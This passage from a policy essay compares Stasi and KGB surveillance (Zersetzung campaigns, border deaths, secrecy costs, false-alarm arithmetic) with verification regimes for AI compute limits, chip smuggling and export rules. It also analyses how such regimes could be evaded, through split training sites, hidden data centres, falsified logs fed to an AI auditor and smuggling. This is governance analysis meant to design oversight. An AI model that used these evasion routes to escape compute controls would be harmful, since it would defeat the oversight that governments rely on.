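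Mulligan also describes a limit. Spies sometimes leave messages in what looks like rubbish, such as a paper cup, and people drop so many cups in every city every day that no camera system could easily pick out the one with a message in it. But a security service could check every cup dropped by someone it already suspected.

Leaked files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system, give a rare inside view of such work. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, report that Geedge's researchers were exploring how large language models could combine people's locations, contacts and browsing histories to predict the next actions of people they considered harmful. The company has exported its systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

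The files are good evidence of what Geedge wanted to build, but they don't show that its predictions worked. In documents from 2024, the researchers complained of a shortage of AI chips, and they later turned to older methods that needed fewer chips. Benson and Goldstein attribute this to American export controls, which they want to tighten. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. If they are right, a limit on AI compute could also slow the development of AI surveillance.

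Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, think AI is useful for recognising known suspects, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human officers. They think it is much less reliable at searching millions of ordinary people for the few unknown people who might cause trouble.

Recognising people also doesn't guarantee that they will obey. After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but many women continued to defy the rules. When millions of people protested in January 2026, the government relied on gunfire to stay in power.

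### Why rare violations produce so many false alarms

Suppose the police monitor a million people, ten of whom are planning a serious crime. An AI system correctly flags 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about ten planners and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alert in a thousand will be correct.

This is called the base-rate problem, because the result depends on how common the violation is to begin with. The general formula is:

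share of alerts that are correct = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of people or sites that break the rule, d is the share of violators the system flags, and f is the share of innocent cases it flags. When p is tiny, the false alarms (the second term of the denominator) far outnumber the correct flags.

Around 1960, the Lithuanian KGB had about 1,200 staff in a republic of 2.7 million people. An AI system with a 1% false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 27,000 people, or about 22 for each member of staff. Even in the later 1960s, KGB officers there received only a couple of alerts each per year, so the system would have given them far more work, nearly all of it pointless.

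The problem is much smaller when there are fewer things to check. The table uses the same made-up accuracy and the same number of violations for three things that could be monitored.

| What the system checks | Number checked | Violators | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in a large city | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| AI researchers | 50,000 | 10 | 10 | 500 | 2% |
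| Large data centres | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

An inspectorate could easily visit 20 data centres to find ten violators. Limits on AI compute with a high threshold leave few sites to check, which is a strong argument for them. A threshold of 16 chips would add many small sites, most of them harmless. Inspectors could also face too many false alarms inside large data centres if they used AI to judge every job. A million jobs with ten violations among them would produce the same 10,000 false alarms as the city.

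For some tasks, better AI might wrongly flag only one innocent person in 100,000, which would produce about ten false alarms in the city instead of 10,000. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far in saying that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. A second check could also remove many false alarms, provided it didn't make the same mistakes as the first. For example, both might flag an unusual but legal training run.

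The police can also reduce false alarms by setting a stricter cut-off for what counts as suspicious, but they will then miss more violators. A cut-off strict enough to reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.1% might catch only seven of the ten planners and still flag 1,000 innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that authoritarian governments swing between strict and loose settings as each causes problems. They give no measured false-alarm rate for any system in use, so the size of the problem in practice remains unknown.

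Their main example is China's health code, an app-based system used during the COVID-19 pandemic. It gave people a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they could travel or leave home. It sent some people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Anger at the wider restrictions led to protests in November 2022, and the government abruptly relaxed the rules in December. The health code relied on rigid cut-offs, so it is weaker evidence about today's AI models, but it shows how an automated system's mistakes can add to public anger.

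A false alarm about a data centre would usually do much less harm than one about a person. It might lead to an unnecessary inspection and expose some trade secrets, whereas a citizen the police wrongly flagged could lose a job or be locked up.

### False records and unwelcome reports

AI can find some lies by comparing records. Software would immediately have caught the inflated averages in the inspection report on the Polish office at Piła. It would have had more trouble detecting the invented recruitment in Kielce, because the informer's file contained no sign that it was false.

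AI also helps people who invent information. Mulligan warns that an informant could give a language model his past reports and details of his workplace, and ask it for plausible new secrets to sell. He could do this on his own computer, so no AI company would notice. Mulligan also cites a model that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but he expects it to do worse elsewhere. Even at 98%, if inspectors interviewed 1,000 data-centre employees and five were lying, the model would wrongly accuse about 20 honest ones.

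Officials can corrupt an automated system too. In 2022, when thousands of people in China's Henan province could not withdraw their savings from rural banks, local officials reportedly turned some depositors' health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to hide alerts when their superiors want stability and exaggerate them when they want vigilance. A company could similarly give an AI auditor false logs to hide a forbidden training run. The auditor would need evidence that the company didn't control, such as readings from a sealed power meter.

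Secrecy can keep records from AI just as it kept them from people. A modern model could have added up the Soviet defence accounts quickly, but only for someone allowed to see them all, and secrecy rules denied most of the Politburo that access.

AI would also have made little difference to Ulbricht's dislike of bad news. He could have ended an AI system's reports on the public mood as easily as he ended the Stasi's, or had its threshold changed so that it reported less discontent. Governments in a compute agreement could make alerts harder to ignore by sending them to every party at once and agreeing in advance how soon each must respond.

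## What abuse and what economic cost did surveillance bring?

The secret police could harm people with the information they collected without understanding most of it. From the mid-1970s the Stasi used private information about its critics to ruin their careers, friendships and marriages, usually without the victims knowing who was responsible.

### Campaigns without a trial

The Stasi called this method *Zersetzung*, which means something like "corrosion" and came from a military term for breaking an enemy's morale. In its first decades the Stasi had arrested people it regarded as enemies. In *Zersetzung* (2025), LAkD, the Brandenburg office that deals with the legacy of the dictatorship, attributes the change in method to foreign policy. After signing a treaty with West Germany in 1972, East Germany joined the United Nations and promised in the Helsinki accords of 1975 to respect human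 rights. Embassies and foreign reporters moved into East Berlin, and arresting critics became embarrassing.

The Stasi's minister, Mielke, set out the alternative to prosecution in Directive 1/76, which Stasi-Mediathek reproduces. Officers were to destroy a person's reputation by mixing true, checkable facts with false claims that were believable and impossible to disprove. They were also to arrange failures at work to undermine the person's confidence, and to stir up envy and suspicion within opposition groups. Officers could use these methods, called *Zersetzung*, to close a case without a prosecution, so the victim had no charge to answer.

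One target was Siegfried Reiprich, who belonged to a circle of critics in Jena. When the Stasi arrested several of them in November 1976, it deliberately left him free and spread hints that he was an informer. Interrogators told the prisoners, or let them believe, that he had testified against them. The state later deported the prisoners to the West without trial, and some of them accused him publicly. The rumour did not end completely until people could read the Stasi's files.

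In 1983 the Stasi targeted a pastor in the Pankow district of Berlin who was active in a church peace group. It circulated doctored photographs that mocked her partner as a deceived husband. After four weeks she complained to the police. The Stasi then had the police question her friends, relatives and even strangers about the supposed affair, and they would not let her withdraw the complaint. They dropped the investigation months later without a result.

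Officers also secretly entered homes and left small signs of their visits. One woman kept finding things changed in her very tidy flat. LAkD writes that this drove her mad, because she could find no rational explanation.

Some Stasi campaigns were too obvious to work. Strangers kept arriving at the home of the dissident Wolfgang Templin to buy or sell things, because someone had answered their advertisements in his name. He collected the cards they had received and showed them to the next angry visitors. After someone announced deliveries of live chicks and detectives came to ask about his business dealings, he told his story to the West German magazine *Der Spiegel*. The Stasi stopped the campaign after the magazine reported it.

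In 2007 Saxony's commissioner for the Stasi files estimated that about 5,000 people had suffered lasting harm from such campaigns. The number is hard to establish because a victim may have blamed a friend or spouse and never asked to see a file. The Stasi also used the method in the West. Until recently, German law gave people targeted there no claim to official rehabilitation. They can now apply, according to LASD, LAkD's counterpart in Saxony. The change was part of a reform the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, passed in January 2025.

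### Prison and death for leaving

Prison harmed many more people, including more than 75,000 whom courts jailed for trying to escape. The Stasi's investigators originally dealt mainly with crimes against the state, but under Honecker they worked mostly on illegal border crossings and people who wanted to emigrate.

Some prisoners tried to escape again after their release. *Die Todesopfer an der Berliner Mauer 1961-1989* (Hertle and Nooke, 2011) examines the lives of the 101 people who died trying to get over the Berlin Wall. About a quarter had been in conflict with the authorities, and most of those had been in prison for political reasons, often for an earlier escape attempt. Applying for an exit permit was safer. Researchers at the University of Potsdam examined almost 9,000 applications and found that the state had prosecuted and jailed only a small percentage of the applicants. But applicants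 were among the main targets of *Zersetzung*.

On 13 August 2026, the 65th anniversary of the Berlin Wall, German readers could find two different death tolls. Euronews' *Vor 65 Jahren erbaut* (2026) gave 140, while ntv's *Wie der Mauerbau bis heute nachwirkt* (2026) had the headline "915 dreams of freedom killed". Both numbers come from careful research, but they count different things. The 140 died at the Berlin Wall between 1961 and 1989, including eight border guards and 31 people who were not trying to escape. The 915 are all the recorded deaths of Germans at any of the relevant borders from 1948. They include 236 East German border guards, of whom 204 died in accidents, so ntv's headline is wrong about many of them.

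The researchers' breakdown in *Todesfälle bei Fluchtversuchen über die Ostsee und an den Grenzen von Ostblockstaaten* gives 425 deaths during escape attempts.

| Where | Deaths during escape attempts |
|---|---|
| Baltic Sea | 135 |
| Border with West Germany | 133 |
| Berlin | 103 |
| Borders of other Soviet-bloc states | 54 |
| Total | 425 |

Another 121 deaths are suspected cases, 105 of them in the Baltic. If about 5,600 people tried to escape by sea, roughly one in 40 died, or one in 23 if all the suspected Baltic cases were escapers.

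One of the dead was Beate Grunewald, a 27-year-old telegraph operator from Leipzig, whose case is described in *Bei Fluchtversuchen starben in der Ostsee und an den Grenzen von Ostblockstaaten* (Forschungskonsortium "Eiserner Vorhang", 2023). She and her fiancé disappeared with a folding boat in early November 1969. Walkers found her body on a beach, wearing many layers of clothing and a child's swimming ring. A man who said he was from the Stasi told them that the couple had apparently refused to board a patrol ship and had drowned in rough water. Her brother saw that the back of the boat was torn to shreds and suspected gunfire. Investigators reexamined the deaths in the 1990s but could not establish what had happened.

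East Germany hid many deaths. According to Hertle and Sälter, West Germans knew around 1989 of about 200 people who had died at the Wall and the border with West Germany. Freie Universität Berlin's *Study* (2017) of the border with West Germany, which also drew on East German records, found 262 deaths in the categories that Hertle and Nooke had used in Berlin. Adding Berlin's 140 makes about 400, so West Germans had probably known of only about half. Western observers also raised false alarms, because they sometimes mistook hunters' shots for shootings at escapers and animals often set off mines.

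The Stasi caused some of the false alarms itself. In sectors without mines, a special unit set off practice explosives, followed by cries for help, and an ambulance drove to the border and back. This was meant to make people in nearby towns think the ground was mined.

### How the purpose widened

The Stasi's dated orders let us trace how its tasks grew. It took over the secret inspection of mail in 1951–52, and its staff looked for "anti-democratic" writings and reported on the public mood. In the mid-1950s it began using letters systematically to check on individuals. It opened a special office for embassy mail in 1973, and in 1984 its mail department absorbed the unit that searched the post for customs.

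The rules for investigations changed in a similar way. On 10 September 1952 the Stasi introduced rules for "operational cases", its files on people under investigation. Officers usually opened a case after a tip about an offence. By 1976 Mielke wanted them to start much earlier. *Stasi Guidelines on the Development and Management of “Operational Cases”* (1976), an English translation of the opening pages of his directive, lists prevention before detection among the Stasi's tasks. He told officers to gather material wherever an enemy was likely to attack or anything might "disrupt and impede" the country's development, and to work out "who is who?" in the areas they covered. Someone could come to officers' attention under these rules without having done anything.

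The Stasi arrested people more readily in the 1950s than it did later, when it had more tasks. But once its purpose was to prevent danger, its orders gave officers no clear point at which to stop. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is clearer, because an inspector can say whether a training run exceeds it. A rule against "dangerous AI research" would be much more like Mielke's directive.

Numbers can move too. MIRI's draft treaty would need ever lower thresholds unless governments also restricted research, and that would mean watching researchers.

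### What held the police back

Foreign opinion restrained the Stasi, though it also encouraged secrecy. East Germany's leaders knew that West German police recorded shootings at the Wall and that an office in Salzgitter kept files for later prosecutions. Of the 140 people who died at the Wall, 120 died before the end of 1975. Hertle and Nooke attribute the later decline in deaths mainly to better barriers, which stopped people earlier in their attempts, and partly to the Helsinki accords, after which more people applied to leave and fewer tried to cross.

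After guards shot Michael Bittner at the Wall in November 1986, the Stasi wrote in a report that it was necessary to conceal the incident because the border was politically sensitive. The Stasi took charge of the bodies of people killed at the Wall, and its officers dealt with registry offices and bereaved families. In *The Victims at the Berlin Wall, 1961-1989* (2011), an English account of the same research, Hertle and Nooke add that soldiers usually moved even badly wounded people on army trucks without medical care. Faster treatment could have saved several of them.

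The labor required was another restraint. Mielke told officers to weigh the effort of a method against the expected results. In 1968 the KGB stopped trying to check all foreign mail because it lacked the capacity, one of the few cases in which a secret police force narrowed its own task. *Zersetzung* also took a lot of work, because someone had to find the small advertisements, write to each advertiser in Templin's name and keep doing it for weeks. An AI model could write the same letters in minutes, so governments can no longer count on the labor required to limit such campaigns.

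The party's control of the Stasi did little to protect citizens from the Stasi, though it protected the party much better. Campaigns against individuals needed the approval of a senior Stasi officer, and campaigns against groups or prominent people needed that of Mielke or a deputy. Everyone who approved these plans worked for the organisation that had drafted them, and the whole system existed to carry out the party leadership's policy.

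The law had even less effect. Every East German constitution promised the secrecy of the post, but in November 1989 the last head of the mail department admitted that its work had no clear legal basis. Prosecutors were supposed to supervise the Stasi's criminal investigations, but the Stasi worked largely independently. No East German newspaper could have printed Templin's story, and Reiprich could not look at the file that would have cleared him.

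Secret files also helped people act on grudges. KGB officers dismissed many denunciations, but when they believed one, its target had no chance to reply. Candidates who lost a job through the KGB's vetting could not correct any mistakes in it because they were never shown them.

### The secrecy tax

Surveillance also made the state less efficient. In *Secret Leviathan*, Harrison describes a "secrecy tax" on Soviet government business. Organisations had to spend time and staff following secrecy rules whenever they dealt with one another, and nobody received any revenue from it. Harrison compares it to a tax that the state charges at every stage of production. For example, if five offices handle a piece of business in turn and secrecy adds 5% to the cost each time, the total cost rises by about 28% (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28).

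Harrison measured the burden of Soviet secrecy by the share of an office's paperwork that went to secrecy procedures, and found that this share could be large. As far as he could compare countries, the burden was about ten times as heavy as in modern liberal democracies. Officials could have reduced it by ignoring the rules, but he found that they seldom did so systematically. Because the figures cover only paperwork, they do not show how much poorer secrecy made the country.

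In the late 1940s Stalin unexpectedly tightened the secrecy rules, and the response of officials gives some idea of the effect on behaviour. They now risked punishment for sharing secret information with one another, even when they needed it for their ordinary work. Some had to obey rules they were not allowed to read. As fear spread through the bureaucracy, officials stopped working together and concentrated on protecting themselves. Normal business slowed down and later recovered.

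Harrison treats this as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one thing much as a researcher would in a laboratory. The order came as a surprise, so slow offices are unlikely to have caused the stricter rules. But the rules applied to the whole bureaucracy, so he had no unaffected group to compare it with. The evidence is good on why officials stopped cooperating but weaker on how much work the state lost.

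Vetting did longer-lasting harm. According to Harrison, the KGB's reliance on compromising evidence favored loyalty over competence and conformity over originality. Vetting may also have done little to protect the state, since past records poorly predicted who would cause trouble.

Harrison argues that a little secrecy makes a state more capable, because it keeps out opportunists and troublemakers, but that the Soviet Union went far beyond the useful amount. Åslund, who otherwise praises the book, objects that Harrison gives no evidence that a little secrecy helps. The Nordic countries have been unusually open since the 18th century, and Åslund says they have the least corruption and the most capable governments in the world.

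Åslund is right that Harrison has not proved his point, but the Nordic example does not disprove it, because the Nordic countries have other advantages and even they keep some secrets. Inspection is a simple case where a little secrecy helps. Polish secret police offices used advance notice of an inspection to clear useless informers off their books, and an AI company could use such notice to clear its logs. A verifier for AI compute would need to keep its inspection dates secret, but it could publish its rules, its staff numbers and its findings in general terms.

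### Informers and incomes after 1990

Economists have also tried to measure how much informers harmed local economies. Simply comparing places with more and fewer informers would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more of them in places that were already troubled and might have been poorer after 1990 anyway.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares neighbouring East German counties on opposite sides of a district border. Each district had its own Stasi headquarters, and some recruited more heavily than others. Cottbus had the most informers per head, according to Stasi-Mediathek. Two neighbouring counties could therefore be very similar but have different numbers of informers. Because a county's own number might reflect local unrest, the paper uses only the part of the difference in informer density that came from the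 overall level in each district.

In surveys from after reunification, people from counties with more Stasi informers trusted other people and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes and were more likely to be unemployed and less likely to be self-employed. These effects lasted long after the Stasi was gone.

The comparison across borders is much better evidence than a ranking of counties would be, but district leaders also made other decisions, some of which could have affected later incomes. The informer figures count registered files, including some that belonged to dormant informers, but this error would more likely hide an effect than create one. The result fits Harrison's finding that people in Lithuania who knew informers were everywhere learned to distrust strangers. Such distrust probably makes people less likely to start businesses with strangers.

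### Watching people and watching machines

Some of these harms, such as the Stasi's breaking up of marriages, depended on knowledge of people's private lives that a power meter would not have provided. Others would arise under any system of inspection, even one limited to chips.

| Harm | Would it arise from watching AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Ruined careers and relationships | Only if the records identify people and what they said |
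| Loss of trust | Unlikely from meters, likely from informers or sting operations among staff |
| Prison or death | Depends on the penalties, not on the monitoring |
| Delay and paperwork | Yes |
| Leaks of secrets | Yes |
| A widening purpose | Yes, if governments can lower the threshold or add new rules |

Monitoring computers can become surveillance of people if the records contain personal information. Meter readings do not, but the job logs that Dean and Larsen want AI companies to keep would include researchers' names and, in many cases, customers' conversations with the model. More than a billion people use AI, and some tell it things they would not have put in a letter, so a secret police force would find those logs far more useful than chip counts.

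The cost of delay is easier to estimate. Ten thousand H100-equivalents at $30,000 each cost $300 million. If the chips last five years, each week they sit idle until an inspector approves a job wastes about $1.2 million of that, not counting staff and buildings. A large company could afford a few such weeks, but waiting for approval before every job would be expensive.

The harm from restricting research would be closer to the harm Stalin did to his officials. If scientists risked punishment for sharing certain ideas, many would also avoid permitted ideas close to the banned ones and talk less with colleagues. Supporters of a ban on dangerous AI research might welcome some of that slowdown, but it would probably also slow safety researchers, who use many of the same methods.

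### Guardrails for verification

Baker and colleagues accept that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation, and concentrate information and power. They propose several guardrails, each of which can be judged against the archives.

The exemption for small clusters and home computers is probably the most valuable safeguard, because it would cover nearly everyone. It would need protection against the kind of gradual expansion of surveillance that took place in the Stasi's mail department. Governments could require every party's consent to lower the threshold, and let the inspectors' powers expire unless legislatures renewed them.

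Baker and colleagues also want technology that lets a verifier test a claim without seeing the model, data or code behind it, so that inspectors have none of that material to leak or misuse. A sealed device could compare a company's declaration with its power use and report only whether the two matched. Stasi officers who opened mail, by contrast, could read the whole letter, whatever they were meant to be looking for. But the methods that governments could use now, such as interviews and intelligence work, intrude most on people.

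The devices attached to chips would need checking, because a badly designed network tap would be an excellent tool for spying. Baker and colleagues propose having experts vet these devices extensively and restricting what the devices can do. An owner would want to open a few, chosen at random, to confirm that they match the agreed design.

The last main guardrail concerns tools that could both check and punish. A chip that reports on its own work might also let someone switch it off remotely. Baker and colleagues advise caution with such tools and suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of them for enforcement. Stasi officers needed approval too, but only from their own superiors, who had much weaker reasons to refuse them than rival governments would have to refuse one another.

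Requiring approval from several governments protects those governments from each other, but it gives less protection to people they all distrust. American and Chinese officials might both like a list of everyone able to build advanced AI, and neither would object if the other kept one. Researchers and technicians would need their own protections, including a right to see what inspectors had recorded about them and a court that could order corrections. East Germans gained the right to see their Stasi files only after East Germany ceased to exist.

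## How far could monitoring of AI compute work?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so one compute limit already has a record of enforcement. Researchers have tried to estimate how many chips reached China anyway.

### What officials catch today

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's.

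Indictments and press investigations account for about 282,000. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI used two methods. First, it discounted the allegations for errors and scaled them up for undiscovered cases, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in banned chips in China by what each might sell in a year and added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, which gave about 700,000. Reporters can find the dealers because selling these chips is legal inside China and dealers want customers.

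The count of dealers serves the same purpose as West Germany's register of arrivals from the East, but it is much cruder. Its range runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million smuggled chips, so the public allegations could cover anywhere from an eighth of them to nearly all. The export-end estimate depends on a detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch assumed a rate of 10–80%, most likely about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, but this gives Epoch's estimate little independent support because Epoch borrowed part of CNAS's model.

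Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. In March 2026 American prosecutors brought charges over $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips that employees of the server maker Supermicro had allegedly sent to a front company, which passed them on to China. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out chips. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia could count only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may not all have gone to China.

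The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) links the two cases by alleging that the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Epoch had treated the cases as separate, so if some of the same servers are involved in both, its list counts them twice.

Someone found Megaspeed's gap by comparing its purchases with the machines on the floor, which requires no informers. But a visit helps only if the visitor checks for the right thing. In another case on Epoch's list, a $120 million order triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed.

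Big cases may make up most of the list because a few big operations do most of the smuggling, or because small ones are rarely discovered. Reporters in 2024 found 70 to 100 dealers, many selling a few dozen chips a month, so the list probably misses many small sales. It also leaves out known attempts that failed. The 282,000 figure therefore reflects smuggling discovered after it happened, much as footprints in the bare strip along East Germany's border fence showed that someone had already passed.

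Prosecutors have continued to bring smuggling cases. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company, accused of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Customs records suggest there are more cases to find. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, but the difference might also arise because two countries' trade statistics often disagree about goods that only pass through one of them.

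### The rules of late 2026

All these estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice American rules generally allowed. Counting only smuggled chips was a little like the East German army counting only people who crossed the fence and leaving out those who left by other routes.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap by stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the export controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

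*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Running at half speed, that many chips would need about four months to match the compute behind DeepSeek-R1. The threshold is therefore high enough for a serious project, though not for a leading one.

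The rule adds up the compute in data centres that operate as one, and it covers chips whose use changes after export. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster lists five more countries for which exporters now need licences because of the risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. American-owned buyers are exempt. Enforcement depends on what the exporter knows and on who really owns the customer, which is easier to disguise than a building.

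The US government had loosened the controls earlier in the year. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review licence applications for some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. If that lets more chips in legally, it should make smuggling less attractive, as exit permits gave some East Germans an alternative to crossing the border illegally.

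Six American companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) separately signed a voluntary agreement in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

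The accord does not provide the verified compute reports that the AI Futures Project wants, because an auditor of model safety might never count a company's chips. But it does give each company an outside auditor who could take on the job of counting them later.

### Where the comparison breaks in favour of monitoring

The Stasi had 91,015 employees to watch 16.5 million people. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. In 2023 the world had perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, so visiting them all would have been roughly as big a job as the IAEA's. Large data centres are also expensive to abandon and use too much power to hide easily. Daley calls a big training run a reasonably visible industrial event that can leave evidence before the model is finished.

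Companies and governments can also consent to inspection, a choice people in Jena and Vilnius never had. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found ten promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar means of observation, and seven not to conceal things from them. All 17 came from treaties between two states. A party makes such a promise because it wants the same promise in return. An AI company might accept inspection if its rivals had to accept it too, or as a condition of buying chips.

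The stock of chips also renews much faster than Romania's stock of typewriters did. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that growth continued, after one year a register of only new chips would cover 60% of all the computing power ever sold, and after two years it would cover 84%. Old and smuggled chips would make up a shrinking share. But inspectors would also have far more chips to track, so they would have to automate most of the work.

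### Where it breaks against monitoring

Developers can split training between sites, but they have little reason to do so while large runs are legal, because one big site is simpler. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban would push cheats towards smaller sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each. This would be displacement, as at the East German border, where some escapers went through Hungary and others by sea. Escapers on one route gained nothing from those on another, though, while separate training sites could add up to one large violation.

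For this reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. They also suggest limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 might have fast links inside it but only a slow link to the outside, enough to answer users' questions but too slow to take part efficiently in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors could check the limit without seeing any code, but they would have to get into the building.

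A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Daley adds that developers can now give a finished model some new abilities by letting it compute for longer on each question. An inspector who monitored only training would miss these gains.

The most important difference between surveilling citizens and monitoring AI compute is that the violator may be a state. Unlike the Stasi's targets, a great power can refuse inspection. Daley recalls the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors might tell a test from an earthquake, but they might also spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspection.

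Likewise, a compute record that shows a government kept to a threshold could also show how fast it can assemble chips and which sites do military work. Daley describes a loop in which each side restricts access for fear of spying, which leaves doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more access. Better AI analysis can make this worse by extracting more secrets from the same records.

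When a state refuses to cooperate, nuclear inspectors can presume that it is breaking the rules, as Baker and colleagues note. This helps only if other governments will act on the presumption, and in Iraq they did so only after a war.

Inspectors would also need different skills. Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would learn little from finding them. AI changes so fast that inspectors would have to keep rewriting their procedures, whereas those for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

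### What happens when someone keeps trying

In the East German army's figures, 4.6% of the people who tried to cross the land border got through. Suppose that 20 developers tried to break a compute limit and that each had the same 4.6% chance of escaping detection. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − (1 − 0.046)²⁰ ≈ 0.61

With the 16% success rate of the Baltic coast, it would be 97%.

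| Chance that one attempt escapes detection | At least one success in 1 attempt | In 3 attempts | In 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (land border) | 4.6% | 13% | 61% |
| 16% (Baltic coast) | 16% | 41% | 97% |

Inspectors would have to catch 99.7% of attempts to keep the chance that any of 20 succeeds at 5%, but only 98.3% if there were three attempts. Reducing the number of groups able to try can therefore help as much as improving inspections. Export controls do some of this by concentrating chips in fewer countries. Scher and Thiergart note that a treaty would then also need the cooperation of fewer governments.

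Real attempts to cheat would not be independent. If they all relied on the same blind spot, they would mostly succeed or fail together, so the chance of at least one success would be closer to that of a single attempt. Inspectors who caught one attempt would also learn how to look for the next. But a shared blind spot could let several forbidden projects through at once.

Rates from a border may also be too pessimistic for AI. Someone crossing the strip was in danger for a few hours, and each barrier had one chance to stop them. A training run can last for months, after more months of building and buying. If inspectors had a 10% chance of noticing an illegal run in any given week, a 13-week run would go unnoticed about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). With a 21% weekly chance, it would go unnoticed about 4.6% of the time, which matches the land border's rate.

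That calculation assumes that each week gives inspectors a fresh chance to find a site. If half of all secret sites were so well hidden that inspectors had no chance of finding them, and the other half each had a 20% chance of being found each week, the average chance at the start would still be 10%, but 53% of the sites would remain hidden after 13 weeks. Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya was like the well-hidden sites. Its substation was visible, but analysts misunderstood what they were looking at, and more time did not help them. Inspectors get a new chance when there is a delivery, a repair or an unhappy employee, but they may not get one from another photograph of the same roof.

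Detection also has to come early. Daley writes that a regime which discovers a run only after the developer has finished and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". If governments needed four weeks to agree on a response, inspectors would have nine weeks to find a 13-week run. With a 10% chance of detection each week, they would miss 39% of runs, compared with 25% if they had all 13 weeks.

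One forbidden training run could matter far more than one escape from East Germany did. When someone reached West Germany, East Germany lost one citizen and went on much as before. A developer who finished a forbidden model could copy it and run it on far fewer chips than the training took. The harm would depend on the model, and a run slightly over a cautious threshold might produce nothing dangerous. A policy meant only to slow AI development can tolerate some cheating, but a treaty meant to stop anyone from building superhuman AI can't.

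### How the four kinds of limit compare

| Limit | What officials must watch | Nearest archival case | Likely weak point | Risk of abuse | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Chip sales, shipments and the owners of companies that rent chips | The embargo on computers for the Soviet bloc, and escapes through Hungary | Countries that do not help, and hidden ownership | Low | Slows a rival but can't keep chips out |
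| Verified company reports | A company's whole stock of chips and a log of what they do | Polish inspections of secret police offices | Deciding what a project is for, and auditors who depend on the company | Moderate, because logs can name staff and hold customers' conversations | Workable soon for totals, doubtful for purposes |
| Agreement on thousands of chips | Large data centres and chip factories | Weapons inspections in Iraq | A secret state project, or training split between sites | Low to moderate | Probably good against companies, uncertain against great powers |
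| Treaty with a very low threshold | Clusters of more than 16 chips, and AI researchers | Romania's typewriter registers and the KGB's informers | Small clusters, and ideas that people share in private | High | Workable for large sites, not at the stated limit |

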